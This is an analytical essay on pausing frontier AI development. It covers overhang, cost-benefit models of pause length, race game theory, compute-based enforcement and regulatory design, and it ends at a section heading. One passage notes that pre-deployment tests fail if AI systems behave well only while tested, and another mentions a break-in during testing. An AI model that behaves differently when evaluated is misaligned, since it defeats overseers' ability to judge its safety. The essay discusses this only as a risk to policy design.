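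Researchers can learn from new models without advancing to the next frontier. A pause could allow smaller training runs, like those OpenAI looked to for evidence in August, provided someone checked that these runs were safe.

A pause should also leave researchers plenty of computing power to run the models they already have. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks human researchers are too few and too slow to solve a hard version of the alignment problem quickly. He wants AI systems to do most of the research, which requires capable models and enough chips to run many copies of them. On this view, a year's pause is worth far more once AI can do useful safety research than it would have been in 2023.

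People who don't trust AI to do alignment research need a much longer pause. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, would wait for enhanced humans to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, because scientists would first have to develop the enhancement methods, and the enhanced people would then have to do the research at the speed of a human brain. Software copies of human brains would be much faster once they worked, but by one 2025 estimate, fewer than 500 people work directly on developing them.

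### What builds up during a pause

The size of an overhang depends on which activities a pause allows to continue. If governments stopped only large training runs and computation kept getting cheaper at its historical rate, developers could buy about four times as much computation per dollar after five years and 16 times as much after ten.

Better methods could matter more. Carlsmith cites an estimate that they would reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 180 over five years, with a plausible range of 20 to 4,000. He expects progress to slow during a pause if people do less research and have less computing power for experiments.

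If governments also stopped companies from making better chips and building data centres, developers would resume with roughly the hardware they had before, plus any new methods they had discovered. If research on methods stopped too, very little would build up. Belrose thought governments wouldn't restrict chip research because chips have many other uses. Some proposals now go further than she expected. The data-centre bill in Congress would stop new construction, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban both the infrastructure for advanced AI and research into better algorithms. A broader halt like theirs leaves less overhang, but it sacrifices more while it lasts and is harder to enforce.

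An overhang also lets developers catch up quickly to where they would have been without a pause, but not get ahead of that point, so the danger is the speed. A cap that rose tenfold at a time, as in Finke's example, would spread the catch-up over several models. Belrose replies that even a gradual schedule would release computing power faster than it would have arrived without a pause, and that politicians would probably not stick to the schedule.

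Overhangs seem to be rare in other technologies. After her essay appeared, another researcher searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside cause halted steady improvement and a burst of growth then brought the technology back to its old trend.

Only one case, the land speed record, came close to returning to its old trend after an interruption. The record didn't change from 1939 to 1947 because the war had diverted industry, and significant progress didn't resume until 1963. By then manufacturers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and once drivers put them in cars, the record rose extremely fast for two years. It then stalled again just short of the old trend.

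Other candidates failed. Optical cable capacity stalled and then caught up, but the cause was technical, because engineers needed three improvements to work at once. American industry became much more efficient during Prohibition, yet people drank less alcohol after the ban than before it. One reader suggested aircraft carriers. After the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s lapsed, the American carrier force grew about eightfold during the Second World War. But the United States would have built many ships during a war with Japan even if there had been no treaty.

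The search is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly any important technology has had a halt that governments later lifted completely, so there were few chances to see an overhang. The explanation of why overhangs might be rare is more useful. Governments usually keep some restrictions after a ban ends, investors and skilled workers go elsewhere, and manufacturers have less reason to improve an input when a major customer stops buying it.

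That last point applies strongly to AI, which is one of the main markets for advanced chips, so two common objections to a pause conflict. If a pause drove investors away, as wolajacy fears, chip makers would lose much of the money that pays for better chips, and the overhang would be smaller. If investment continued, the overhang would be larger, but AI funding wouldn't collapse. Overhang is therefore a good argument against a pause that stops only large training runs and then lifts every limit on the same day, but a much weaker one against a broader pause that ends in steps.

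### Lost medicine, science and income

The most serious harm from delay may be the deaths that occur during it. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. A year's delay would mean about 62 million lives lost if superintelligence would have prevented every death, or about 6 million if it would have prevented one in ten. The chance that superintelligence goes wrong lowers both estimates.

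New treatments have to go through trials and reach patients, which could take years even with superintelligent help. But if a cure takes five years to reach people, starting work on it a year late still means they get it a year late.

Lost income is easier to recover from. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would raise the growth of average income from 2% to 5% a year. A one-year pause would then leave people about 3% poorer at every later date than they would have been without it. They would still become far richer than they are now, but later. A delayed scientific discovery is similar, except for anyone who needed it in the meantime.

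A pause also wouldn't postpone all of AI's benefits, since people could keep finding uses for existing models. Carlsmith adds that developers could build narrower systems, or ones that act less independently, which might provide many of the same benefits with less danger. He expects this approach to mean giving up more than its advocates hope. A pause would therefore delay only the benefits that require stronger general-purpose systems, and nobody knows how much those are worth.

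### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how the costs and benefits of waiting determine the best length for a pause. Its figures are invented. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if developers went ahead now, and suppose that work done during a pause reduces it at a steady rate *k*. Let *c* be the cost of each year of delay, measured on the same scale. If *c* is 0.5%, a year's delay is as bad as an extra half a percentage point of catastrophe risk. After a pause of *T* years:

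total loss = *p* · *e*<sup>−*kT*</sup> + *cT*

The risk falls quickly at first and then more slowly, while the cost of delay grows by the same amount every year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it removes risk faster than it adds cost. The best length is therefore:

*T* = ln(*kp*/*c*) / *k* if *kp* is greater than *c*, and otherwise zero

| Starting risk (*p*) | Rate of safety progress (*k*) | Yearly cost (*c*) | Best length | Risk on resuming | Total loss |
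|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.5% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.5% | 6.9 years | 5% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.5% | 6.9 years | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 4.6 years | 1% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.5% | 15 years | 2.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.1% | 15 years | 0.5% | 2.0% |

Faster safety progress can make the best pause either longer or shorter. When progress is very slow, waiting reduces risk too little to justify the delay, and when it is very fast, a short pause is enough. With a starting risk of 10% and a yearly cost of 0.5%, the best pause is at most about 7.4 years, however fast safety progress is.

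The model implies an exit rule, which is to resume development once the remaining risk has fallen to *c*/*k*, because any further delay would cost more than it gained. In the example with *k* = 0.2, developers resume while the chance of catastrophe is still 2.5%, rather than waiting until AI is safe.

The starting risk affects how long a pause lasts but not how much risk remains when it ends. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% today and someone who thinks it is 50% could agree to resume development at 2.5%, though they would probably disagree about when the risk had fallen that far.

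If safety research makes no progress (*k* = 0), the rule gives the strange result that the best pause has zero length, however high the risk. This is correct if developers will eventually go ahead anyway, because waiting then changes only the date. But the formula leaves out the option of never building the technology. So a pause that produces no safety progress should either end or become a deliberate permanent ban, with the losses that would involve.

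The model also omits overhang. In the example with *k* = 0.2, a seven-year pause reduces the total loss from 10% to 6%. If a sudden restart added four percentage points of risk, that gain would disappear.

### Why people disagree about the inputs

Estimates of *p* range from almost nothing to near certainty. The rate *k* may be even harder to estimate, because it depends on how much the risk changes, and nobody can measure the risk even once. An adjudicator could count repaired faults or solved research problems, but would have to guess how much each one reduced the chance of catastrophe. Progress probably won't be steady either, since a breakthrough could remove a lot of risk in a month and years might then pass without another.

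The cost *c* depends partly on whose interests count. Carlsmith puts the average person's chance of dying each year at about 0.75%, or 60 million deaths among 8 billion people, and the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, such as an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would eliminate these dangers, someone who cares only about people alive now would set *c* at about 0.75%, while someone who cares mostly about humanity's whole future would set it at about 0.1%. With *p* = 10% and *k* = 0.2, the best pause lasts 4.9 years if *c* is 0.75% and 15 years if it is 0.1%.

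Carlsmith concludes from the same figures that waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces misalignment risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for several years, though maybe not for decades.

The harm from each year of delay may also change during a pause. Existing AI could make biological attacks more likely, which would make waiting more harmful. Carlsmith counts this as a reason for any pause to start earlier, before the dangerous tools exist. AI tools might instead reduce disease and other dangers, which would make waiting less harmful.

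The formula also shows what someone would have to believe to support a particular delay. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, that is a ten-year delay. With *k* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.5%, a delay of that length is best if the starting risk is about 18%. With a starting risk of 10%, it is best if *c* is only about 0.27%. Plenty of people hold beliefs like these, so the proposal isn't extreme by this measure. But with *c* at 0.5%, someone who puts the risk at 2% would have no reason to wait.

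### What published models recommend

Bostrom's paper contains the most detailed calculations, but it counts only the interests of people already alive. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is slightly more than 40. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

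The 97% figure shows how misleading an average can be. One reader observed that the same calculation would justify killing 97% of people to give 1,400 years each to the remaining 3%, which hardly anyone would accept.

When Bostrom allows for waiting, the answers become less extreme. These are some of his best delays for different starting risks and rates of safety progress:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
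|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom's best delay depends on values as well as facts. For a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the table gives a delay of 8.1 months. This rises to 2.6 years if people care 3% less about each successive year. It drops to zero if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, then goes back up to 1.1 years if people also value each extra year less the more years they have.

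Bostrom's assumed death rate matters even more. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, to get an average of 40 remaining years of life. Carlsmith thinks this is too high, and Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day supports him, because it comes to less than 0.8% of the world's population each year. Using Carlsmith's 0.75% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the delay from 8.1 months to about 11 years. That is too long, because people alive today would age during the delay and die at a higher rate. But the true rate over the next few years is much closer to Carlsmith's figure, so the delay from Bostrom's basic model is probably too short.

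In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and worries that AI could prevent him from reaching 65. His reading of the paper is partly fair, because many of Bostrom's cases favour reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) faster than the default when planners can choose how quickly to reach it as well as how long to pause afterwards.

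Bostrom favors hurrying and then pausing because he expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the real system. He assumes that safety research will advance very rapidly for the first weeks or months after AGI becomes possible, then slow as researchers use up the easier ideas. Under these assumptions, the best pause comes just before full deployment and often lasts from a few months to a few years. Belrose similarly thinks researchers need strong models to study. Bostrom's approach also assumes that developers can keep a finished system safe before deploying it, which looks optimistic because the July break-in happened during testing.

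In another version, researchers test the system repeatedly during the pause, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. Planners can then choose a rule instead of a launch date, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. The tests can separate a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but they usually can't tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They still improve the expected result if the people in charge are willing to act on them. This rule is the closest thing in the timing literature to an exit condition, but it would fail if systems learned to behave well only during tests.

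Other economic and philosophical work takes future generations into account. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), planners weigh the danger of launching superintelligence against the other existential risks that accumulate while they wait. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Selfish people who mainly want to survive should accept an even higher risk, so making AI somewhat safer might encourage them to launch it sooner.

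Leopold Aschenbrenner reached a conclusion more favourable to speed in a 2020 paper on economic growth and existential risk, and developed the argument with Philip Trammell in 2024. His model includes a dangerous period when people can build doomsday technologies but aren't yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth can shorten this period and improve humanity's long-term chances, even if it increases the danger at first. The argument is strongest when the danger depends on how long the period lasts. If most of the danger comes from launching one particular system, launching it sooner doesn't reduce the danger and may leave less time to prepare. The model is also about growth in general, rather than speeding up frontier AI while safety research stays the same.

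The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in 2024, asking how long society should run an AI that raises growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. His answer depends heavily on how much people value extra income once they are comfortable. If AI also reduces death rates, people should tolerate a much larger total risk.

None of these models establishes how long a real pause should last. In all of them, the best time to resume depends on both the remaining danger and what further waiting would achieve, which matters for exit conditions.

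### When restraint helps and when it backfires

Carlsmith thinks a wise and well-coordinated civilisation would probably delay superintelligence by several years while learning to make it safe. He is much less sure about existing governments. He thinks restraint helps most when the risk is substantial, safety research is making progress, and whoever imposes the limits can lift them once the evidence is good enough.

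He criticises advocates who would keep a restriction until there was a formal proof of safety or an extremely broad consensus. Other dangers continue during a pause, so a standard that high could leave humanity worse off. He would prefer a new limit at each level of capability, with an achievable standard for moving to the next, so that nobody would have to decide all at once that the whole problem was solved. The standards might even have to change if unapproved projects were catching up.

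Restraint could backfire by concentrating power. Carlsmith worries less about this when a government only approves or blocks what companies do, much as aviation regulators certify planes but don't build them. He worries much more when governments merge AI development into one project, or when one country uses overwhelming military strength to stop everyone else. Whoever controlled the permitted AI might then be able to abuse it with little opposition. A pause could also give societies time to build better checks on such power, so its overall effect is hard to predict.

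Democracies might also lose ground to authoritarian governments that kept developing AI or used the time to catch up. Carlsmith thinks some people in AI safety are too reluctant to admit this, because they see permanent authoritarian rule as trivial compared with extinction, or because they don't want to encourage a race.

A badly run pause could also cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. For these reasons, Carlsmith wants governments to build the means to slow down without assuming that they should always use them. He also rejects the idea that the AI safety community should give up technical research and work only for a ban. He doubts that an international pause could last for decades, mainly because governments would struggle to detect secret research on better algorithms. If it ended after a few years, people would need to have made progress on technical safety research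 by then.

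## Could rivals be held to a pause until it ended?

Even a pause with a well-written exit condition can end early if one participant secretly resumes development. Fear of this may also stop a pause from starting. How serious the problem is depends on what a participant could gain by cheating and whether the others would notice in time to respond.

### The incentive to cheat

Suppose two evenly matched countries could each build superintelligence. Whoever builds it safely first gets a benefit worth 100, and the other gets nothing. If both pause, each keeps an even chance of building it safely later, which is worth 50. A country that races while the other pauses gets there first, but every racing project has a separate 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs both countries 100. Country A's result comes first in each cell:

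| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 50, 50 | −15, 70 |
| A races | 70, −15 | 8, 8 |

A country that races alone has an 85% chance of gaining 100 and a 15% chance of losing 100, for an average result of 70. If both countries race, there is a 28% chance that at least one project ends in catastrophe, and each country's average result drops to 8.

A does better by racing whether B pauses (70 instead of 50) or races (8 instead of −15). B is in the same position, so both race, although both would have been better off if both had paused. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

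AI companies face a similar choice. 80,000 Hours points out that every week one of them holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Some companies' safety rules now account for this pressure. In 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Anthropic decided in 2026 that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). The employees who signed the July letter also described "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries; the blogger Zvi reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

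### When stopping serves a country's own interest

The first table treats a catastrophe as exactly as bad as winning is good. Many people would consider the end of civilisation much worse than that, and a higher cost changes the game:

| Cost of a catastrophe | If the rival pauses | If the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Pause 50, race 70 | Pause −15, race 8 | Race |
| 250 | Pause 50, race 48 | Pause −38, race −33 | Do what the rival does |
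| 300 | Pause 50, race 40 | Pause −45, race −47 | Pause |

Once the cost passes about 233, a country no longer gains by racing against a rival that has paused. Above about 283, it should pause even if the rival races, because the danger added by a second racing project would outweigh the value of its chance of winning.

These tables simplify an argument that Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make with a more general model. They reject the common view that a moratorium on superintelligence must be against a country's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause, with none. The result depends on four things: how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how costly a catastrophe would be, and how uncertain everyone is about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.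 They find four possible situations:

- In *Safe Harmony*, both states pause because a catastrophe would cost too much.
- In *Preemption*, both race because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In *Trust*, each would pause if it could be confident that the other would too.
- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses, but the state that is behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

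American opponents of a pause have more reason to fear subversion than any other outcome, because the United States is ahead. An agreement would have to make racing unattractive to China, which is behind, and reassuring China about American intentions would not be enough.

A pause is easier to keep when the winner of a race would have a smaller advantage over the loser, so a promise to share the benefits could help. In the simplified example, if the loser got 30 instead of nothing, the first threshold would fall from 233 to 133. Greater uncertainty about how to build superintelligence usually helps too, because neither side can be sure of winning a race. A breakthrough that made superintelligence look close could therefore undermine a pause.

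The 15% is a judgement informed by surveys. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%, but in one large survey between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. A government that put the risk at 2% would be much more inclined to race.

A larger problem is that Roussel and colleagues model a pause as extra safety that slows a state down but still lets it win, which is closer to careful development than to a halt. Each state also chooses only once, so the model leaves out the decision of when to resume.

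In the simplified example, pausing is worth 50 only because each country still has a chance to build superintelligence later. If both expected the pause to last forever, that value would fall to zero, and a country would gain by racing alone as long as the loss from a catastrophe was below about 567. A believable exit condition therefore helps enforce a pause, because it gives participants something to lose by cheating.

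Governments also act on the risk they perceive, whatever the true risk is. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising, citing open letters from researchers and polls such as a 2023 survey in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about extinction from AI. These are weak evidence of what presidents and generals believe. The paper is also a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition the paper defends.

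### A prize that ends the game

Countries that deal with each other for years can often keep a bargain that neither would keep if they met only once. If the first table described yearly trade, a country that broke the bargain would gain 20 in the first year but lose 42 a year once its partner retaliated. It would therefore keep the bargain unless it cared very little about the future.

In a race for superintelligence, the threat of retaliation in later rounds may not hold rivals to a pause. If one side defects and gains enough power to dominate everyone else, the others never get a later round in which to retaliate. Anthropic gave a milder version of this warning when it proposed a mechanism for pausing, writing that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

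One good reply is that the prize may be less decisive than people assume, as one of Roussel's co-authors has argued elsewhere. Another is that racing takes months, so a rival that notices a breach early can resume development before anyone has won.

The first table shows how much this second reply could achieve. Suppose B discovers A's secret project soon enough to rejoin the race on equal terms. A then gets 8 if B finds out and 70 if it doesn't, so even with far from perfect inspectors, cheating is worse for A than pausing as long as the chance of discovery is above about 32%.

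They would have to be quick, however. If B rejoined several months behind, A would keep part of its advantage, and deterring A would take a higher chance of discovery. A government that saw no danger in AI would be even harder to deter. If A saw no risk of catastrophe, it would expect to get 50 if it was caught, the same as if it had paused, and 100 if it wasn't. It would have nothing to lose by trying unless other countries could punish it, for example with sanctions. Inspection therefore works best between governments that already believe AI is dangerous.

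### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow down, as Nautilus noted in October. Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September for fear of losing ground to China, Homeland Security Newswire reports. Supporters of the race can also point to Chinese companies. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a unilateral moratorium. It noted that shortly after the 2025 statement calling for a ban, the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

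On this evidence, the two countries are closest to Preemption. But Trump objects to stopping while China continues, and that objection would be much weaker if China verifiably stopped too. He also said at the United Nations that he wants to encourage superintelligence, which is a separate obstacle that no inspection system would remove.

People often confuse these two objections. Scott Alexander satirises this confusion in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. A supporter of a pause keeps explaining that both countries would stop training new models but people could still use existing ones. The opponent keeps asking what would happen when China raced ahead. The supporter would rather discuss the harder possibilities, that China might refuse to sign an agreement or might sign one and secretly cheat.

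### Stopping without an agreement

Alexander supports a worldwide pause but objects to companies and countries stopping on their own. In his essay "Against SURA", he coined the abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". His definition, quoted in Zvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, is that companies that take alignment seriously must stop, their employees should quit, and countries that share their concern should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others to keep racing.

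Alexander calls a negotiated global pause Plan A and everything else Plan C. He prefers Plan A but thinks it will probably fail, in which case he wants the most careful companies to be ahead. Under Plan C they would build dangerous AI early, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals were about to overtake them. If those companies had stopped and their safety researchers had resigned, nobody could do this.

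He had made part of this case three years earlier in *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's review of the 2023 debate. He warned that if America paused and China didn't, the only change in the race would be that China had caught up. Poor enforcement would mainly hurt the companies that care most about safety, because they are also the most likely to obey a pause.

Alexander's confidence in Plan C is harder to justify. He puts the overall chance of doom at 25%, and thinks a really good version of Plan C would have a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Zvi agrees that people should prepare for Plan A to fail, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But Zvi doubts that moderate steps towards stopping do much harm, because public resignations also raise the alarm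 and make a global pause more likely.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C has the same practical result as openly nationalist plans to win the race. He points out that supporters of both consider themselves the good side and want to accelerate so that they get there first. This matters for any later agreement because a rival government can see that an American company is training a stronger model but can't see that the company means to use its lead for safety, so the rival has a strong reason to speed up.

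#### Irving's conditional version

In a reply on 3 November, Geoffrey Irving accuses Alexander of attacking the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving prefers a plan in which one company stops, then restarts if its rivals don't follow. The company would define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating one definition for the whole industry. It would then work with other companies and countries to adapt and strengthen the definition.

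The restart rule is itself an exit condition, but it depends on how rivals behave, not on whether AI has become safe. The company would lose at most the part of its lead that it used up while waiting, so a company with a long lead could risk a pause.

Irving doesn't think it would be simpler to get companies to promise to pause if others do. They would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing and why, which companies seldom do. His own plan has a milder form of this problem, because the company that pauses must eventually judge whether others have followed. For example, one rival might stop its largest training runs but continue reinforcement learning, while another might only promise to stop. A definite rule would help, such as restarting after 90 days unless two named competitors had halted the same kind of work.

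Those competitors would also want proof that the first company had really stopped. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical personal blog, complains that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the company delayed its pre-training run, because outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the new one. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, since in October its stock-market prospectus had also disclosed a delay, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. That may satisfy an investor, but a rival deciding whether to halt its own work would need better evidence, perhaps from the checks by other laboratories that Anthropic proposed in June.

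#### If the United States slowed down alone

A country could also restrain its companies without waiting for a treaty. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, a technique called *distillation*, and buy training data at a lower price a few months after American companies have paid full price.

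The estimate starts from computing power. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese laboratories seem to make up about half of that through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. If the Americans slowed down, their rivals would have less to copy and would slow down too. ChinaTalk therefore expects limits on computing power or on automated research to shrink the American lead considerably but not eliminate it. If American companies kept building but delayed public release, the true gap would probably stay about the same and might widen.

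This argument depends on copying, which may be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, Chinese companies will fall further behind, but they will also depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

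The argument also supports a slowdown much better than a full stop. Once American capabilities stop advancing, a follower only has to reach them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They thought a pause by the United States and China alone might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. A pause of several years therefore needs nearly every capable country to take part, and some way to check on all of them.

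### Enforcement through chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so inspectors can look for the hardware. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement uses two limits on the computation in a training run:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
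| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is strict enough that it would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model. They think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

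To enforce these limits, the members would first have to find existing chips. They would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, data on electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblower tips. They would then track new chips from the factory, which is easier because so few companies can make them.

The rule would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, a hidden group of 16 would take a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one. The rule would not affect small laboratories, but it would make a single hidden cluster very slow.

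Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, because tamper-resistant monitoring devices on the chips still have to be developed. Members could sanction a country that refused to cooperate, and disrupt its work if necessary. Scher and colleagues admit that the inspections might leak sensitive information, and that the agreement would give up America's lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they consider this better than racing.

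#### The hardwired pause

More than two dozen researchers proposed the hardwired pause in an October 2026 working paper. It would replace training chips with inference-only chips. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by members of the group, says the pause could last a decade or more.

Plans to hold rivals to a pause rely on how few companies make the equipment needed for advanced chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, supplies all of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML in turn depends on one German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors. It would be hard for a country to build a rival supply chain, or to do so in secret.

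The older chips would remain a danger until governments phased them out, so the first years, when the most training chips still existed, would be the hardest to police. The group estimates that to train a model far beyond OpenAI's Astra, a cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that the chips were being used for something else, such as serving customers. Once the older chips were gone, a country that wanted to break the agreement would first have to make new ones, which would give the others much more warning.

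The strength of a pause would also depend on the design of the new chips. Some could have an approved model's weights built into the hardware, which would make them of little use for reinforcement learning, because the weights have to keep changing between attempts. A more flexible chip that accepted new weights could generate the attempts, so a rival breaking the pause would need far fewer hidden training chips, just enough to update the model. Flexible chips would be more useful to customers, so governments would have to choose between convenience and a stronger pause.

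### How a compute cap weakens

The group says the length of a hardwired pause would depend on how quickly training becomes more efficient. How long any fixed limit on computing power works also depends on that.

Take a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, after five years it will need:

10<sup>26</sup> / 3<sup>5</sup> = 10<sup>26</sup> / 243 ≈ 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

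That is below the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. Sixteen hidden H100s could in principle complete the training in about ten months.

Threefold may be too low. The range that Carlsmith cites for five years of progress works out at between about 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. The last row of this table adds an invented tenfold rate, to show what very fast progress would do:

| Yearly improvement | Computation needed after five years | Time on 16 H100s at that point | When the model first fits under 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
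|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10 years | After 7.7 years |
| Threefold | 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 10 months | After 4.2 years |
| 5.3-fold | 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 18 days | After 2.8 years |
| Tenfold | 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 17 hours | After 2 years |

The faster rows probably overstate the danger, because progress would slow if researchers had less computing power for experiments. The research restrictions in Scher and colleagues' draft would slow it further if they were enforceable. It is also unknown whether a model can shrink this far without losing abilities.

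The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on how long a pause can last. Let *D* be the computation that a dangerous model would need today, *H* the largest training run that a cheat could hide, and *g* the yearly improvement in methods. The pause becomes unenforceable after *T* years:

*T* = ln(*D*/*H*) / ln(*g*)

If a dangerous model would need 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP to train today and a cheat could hide a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the pause could last 8.4 years if training methods became three times as efficient each year, 5.5 years if they became 5.3 times as efficient, and four years if they became ten times as efficient. A ten-year pause would be enforceable only if efficiency grew less than about 2.5-fold a year.

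Better inspection would add some time. If it made the largest run that anyone could hide ten times smaller, the pause could last about two years longer at threefold annual improvement, but only one year longer at tenfold. Members could also keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually be regulating computers that universities and ordinary businesses use.

So a pause has a practical deadline even if its treaty sets none, and nobody will know exactly when it falls. If researchers need ten years to meet the exit condition but the limits can be enforced for only six, the pause will end when somebody evades it. Negotiators would have to choose conditions that researchers could plausibly meet before then, or accept from the start that the pause would last only a few years and decide how to use that time.

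## What regulatory paths are there besides an open-ended moratorium?

A limit on computing power weakens over time, so a government should decide what it wants from a restriction before imposing one. Five questions catch most of the ways a restriction can go wrong:

1. Which hazard should it prevent?
2. What trigger starts it?
3. What exit condition ends it?
4. Which adjudicator decides whether the trigger or the exit condition has occurred?
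5. What happens by default if nobody decides?

If nobody has named the hazard, a restriction can miss it without anyone noticing. The condition that triggers the restriction also has to be definite, because companies will dispute it as soon as it costs them money. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, nobody had settled which incidents were "critical" enough to report.

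An exit condition gives developers a reason to do the work that would end the restriction. A company that can't find out what would satisfy the regulator may do better to spend its money on lobbying.

Someone also has to write and revise the thresholds that the adjudicator applies. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a definition that Congress writes into a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court, while an agency can update its own definitions far more easily. It would make sense for Congress to name the hazards and the level of risk it will accept, and for an agency to choose the tests.

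The easiest part of a rule to overlook is what happens if the regulator doesn't decide in time. In a framework that the Institute for Security and Technology commented on, CAISI, the government's testing centre, must evaluate a model before release but can't block it. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway, so a staff shortage leads to more releases. Under a rule that requires approval, the same shortage leads to a longer halt, as in the 2025 suspension of gain-of-function research.

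The US government imposed restrictions in mid-2026 without settling most of these questions in public. Anthropic had to suspend its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials thought the model had similar capabilities. Fortune (2026) describes the process as having few rules and little transparency. The restrictions on Anthropic ended, so a halt can be short even without a published exit condition. But the next company to face a halt would have little idea how to end it.

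### Conditional pauses

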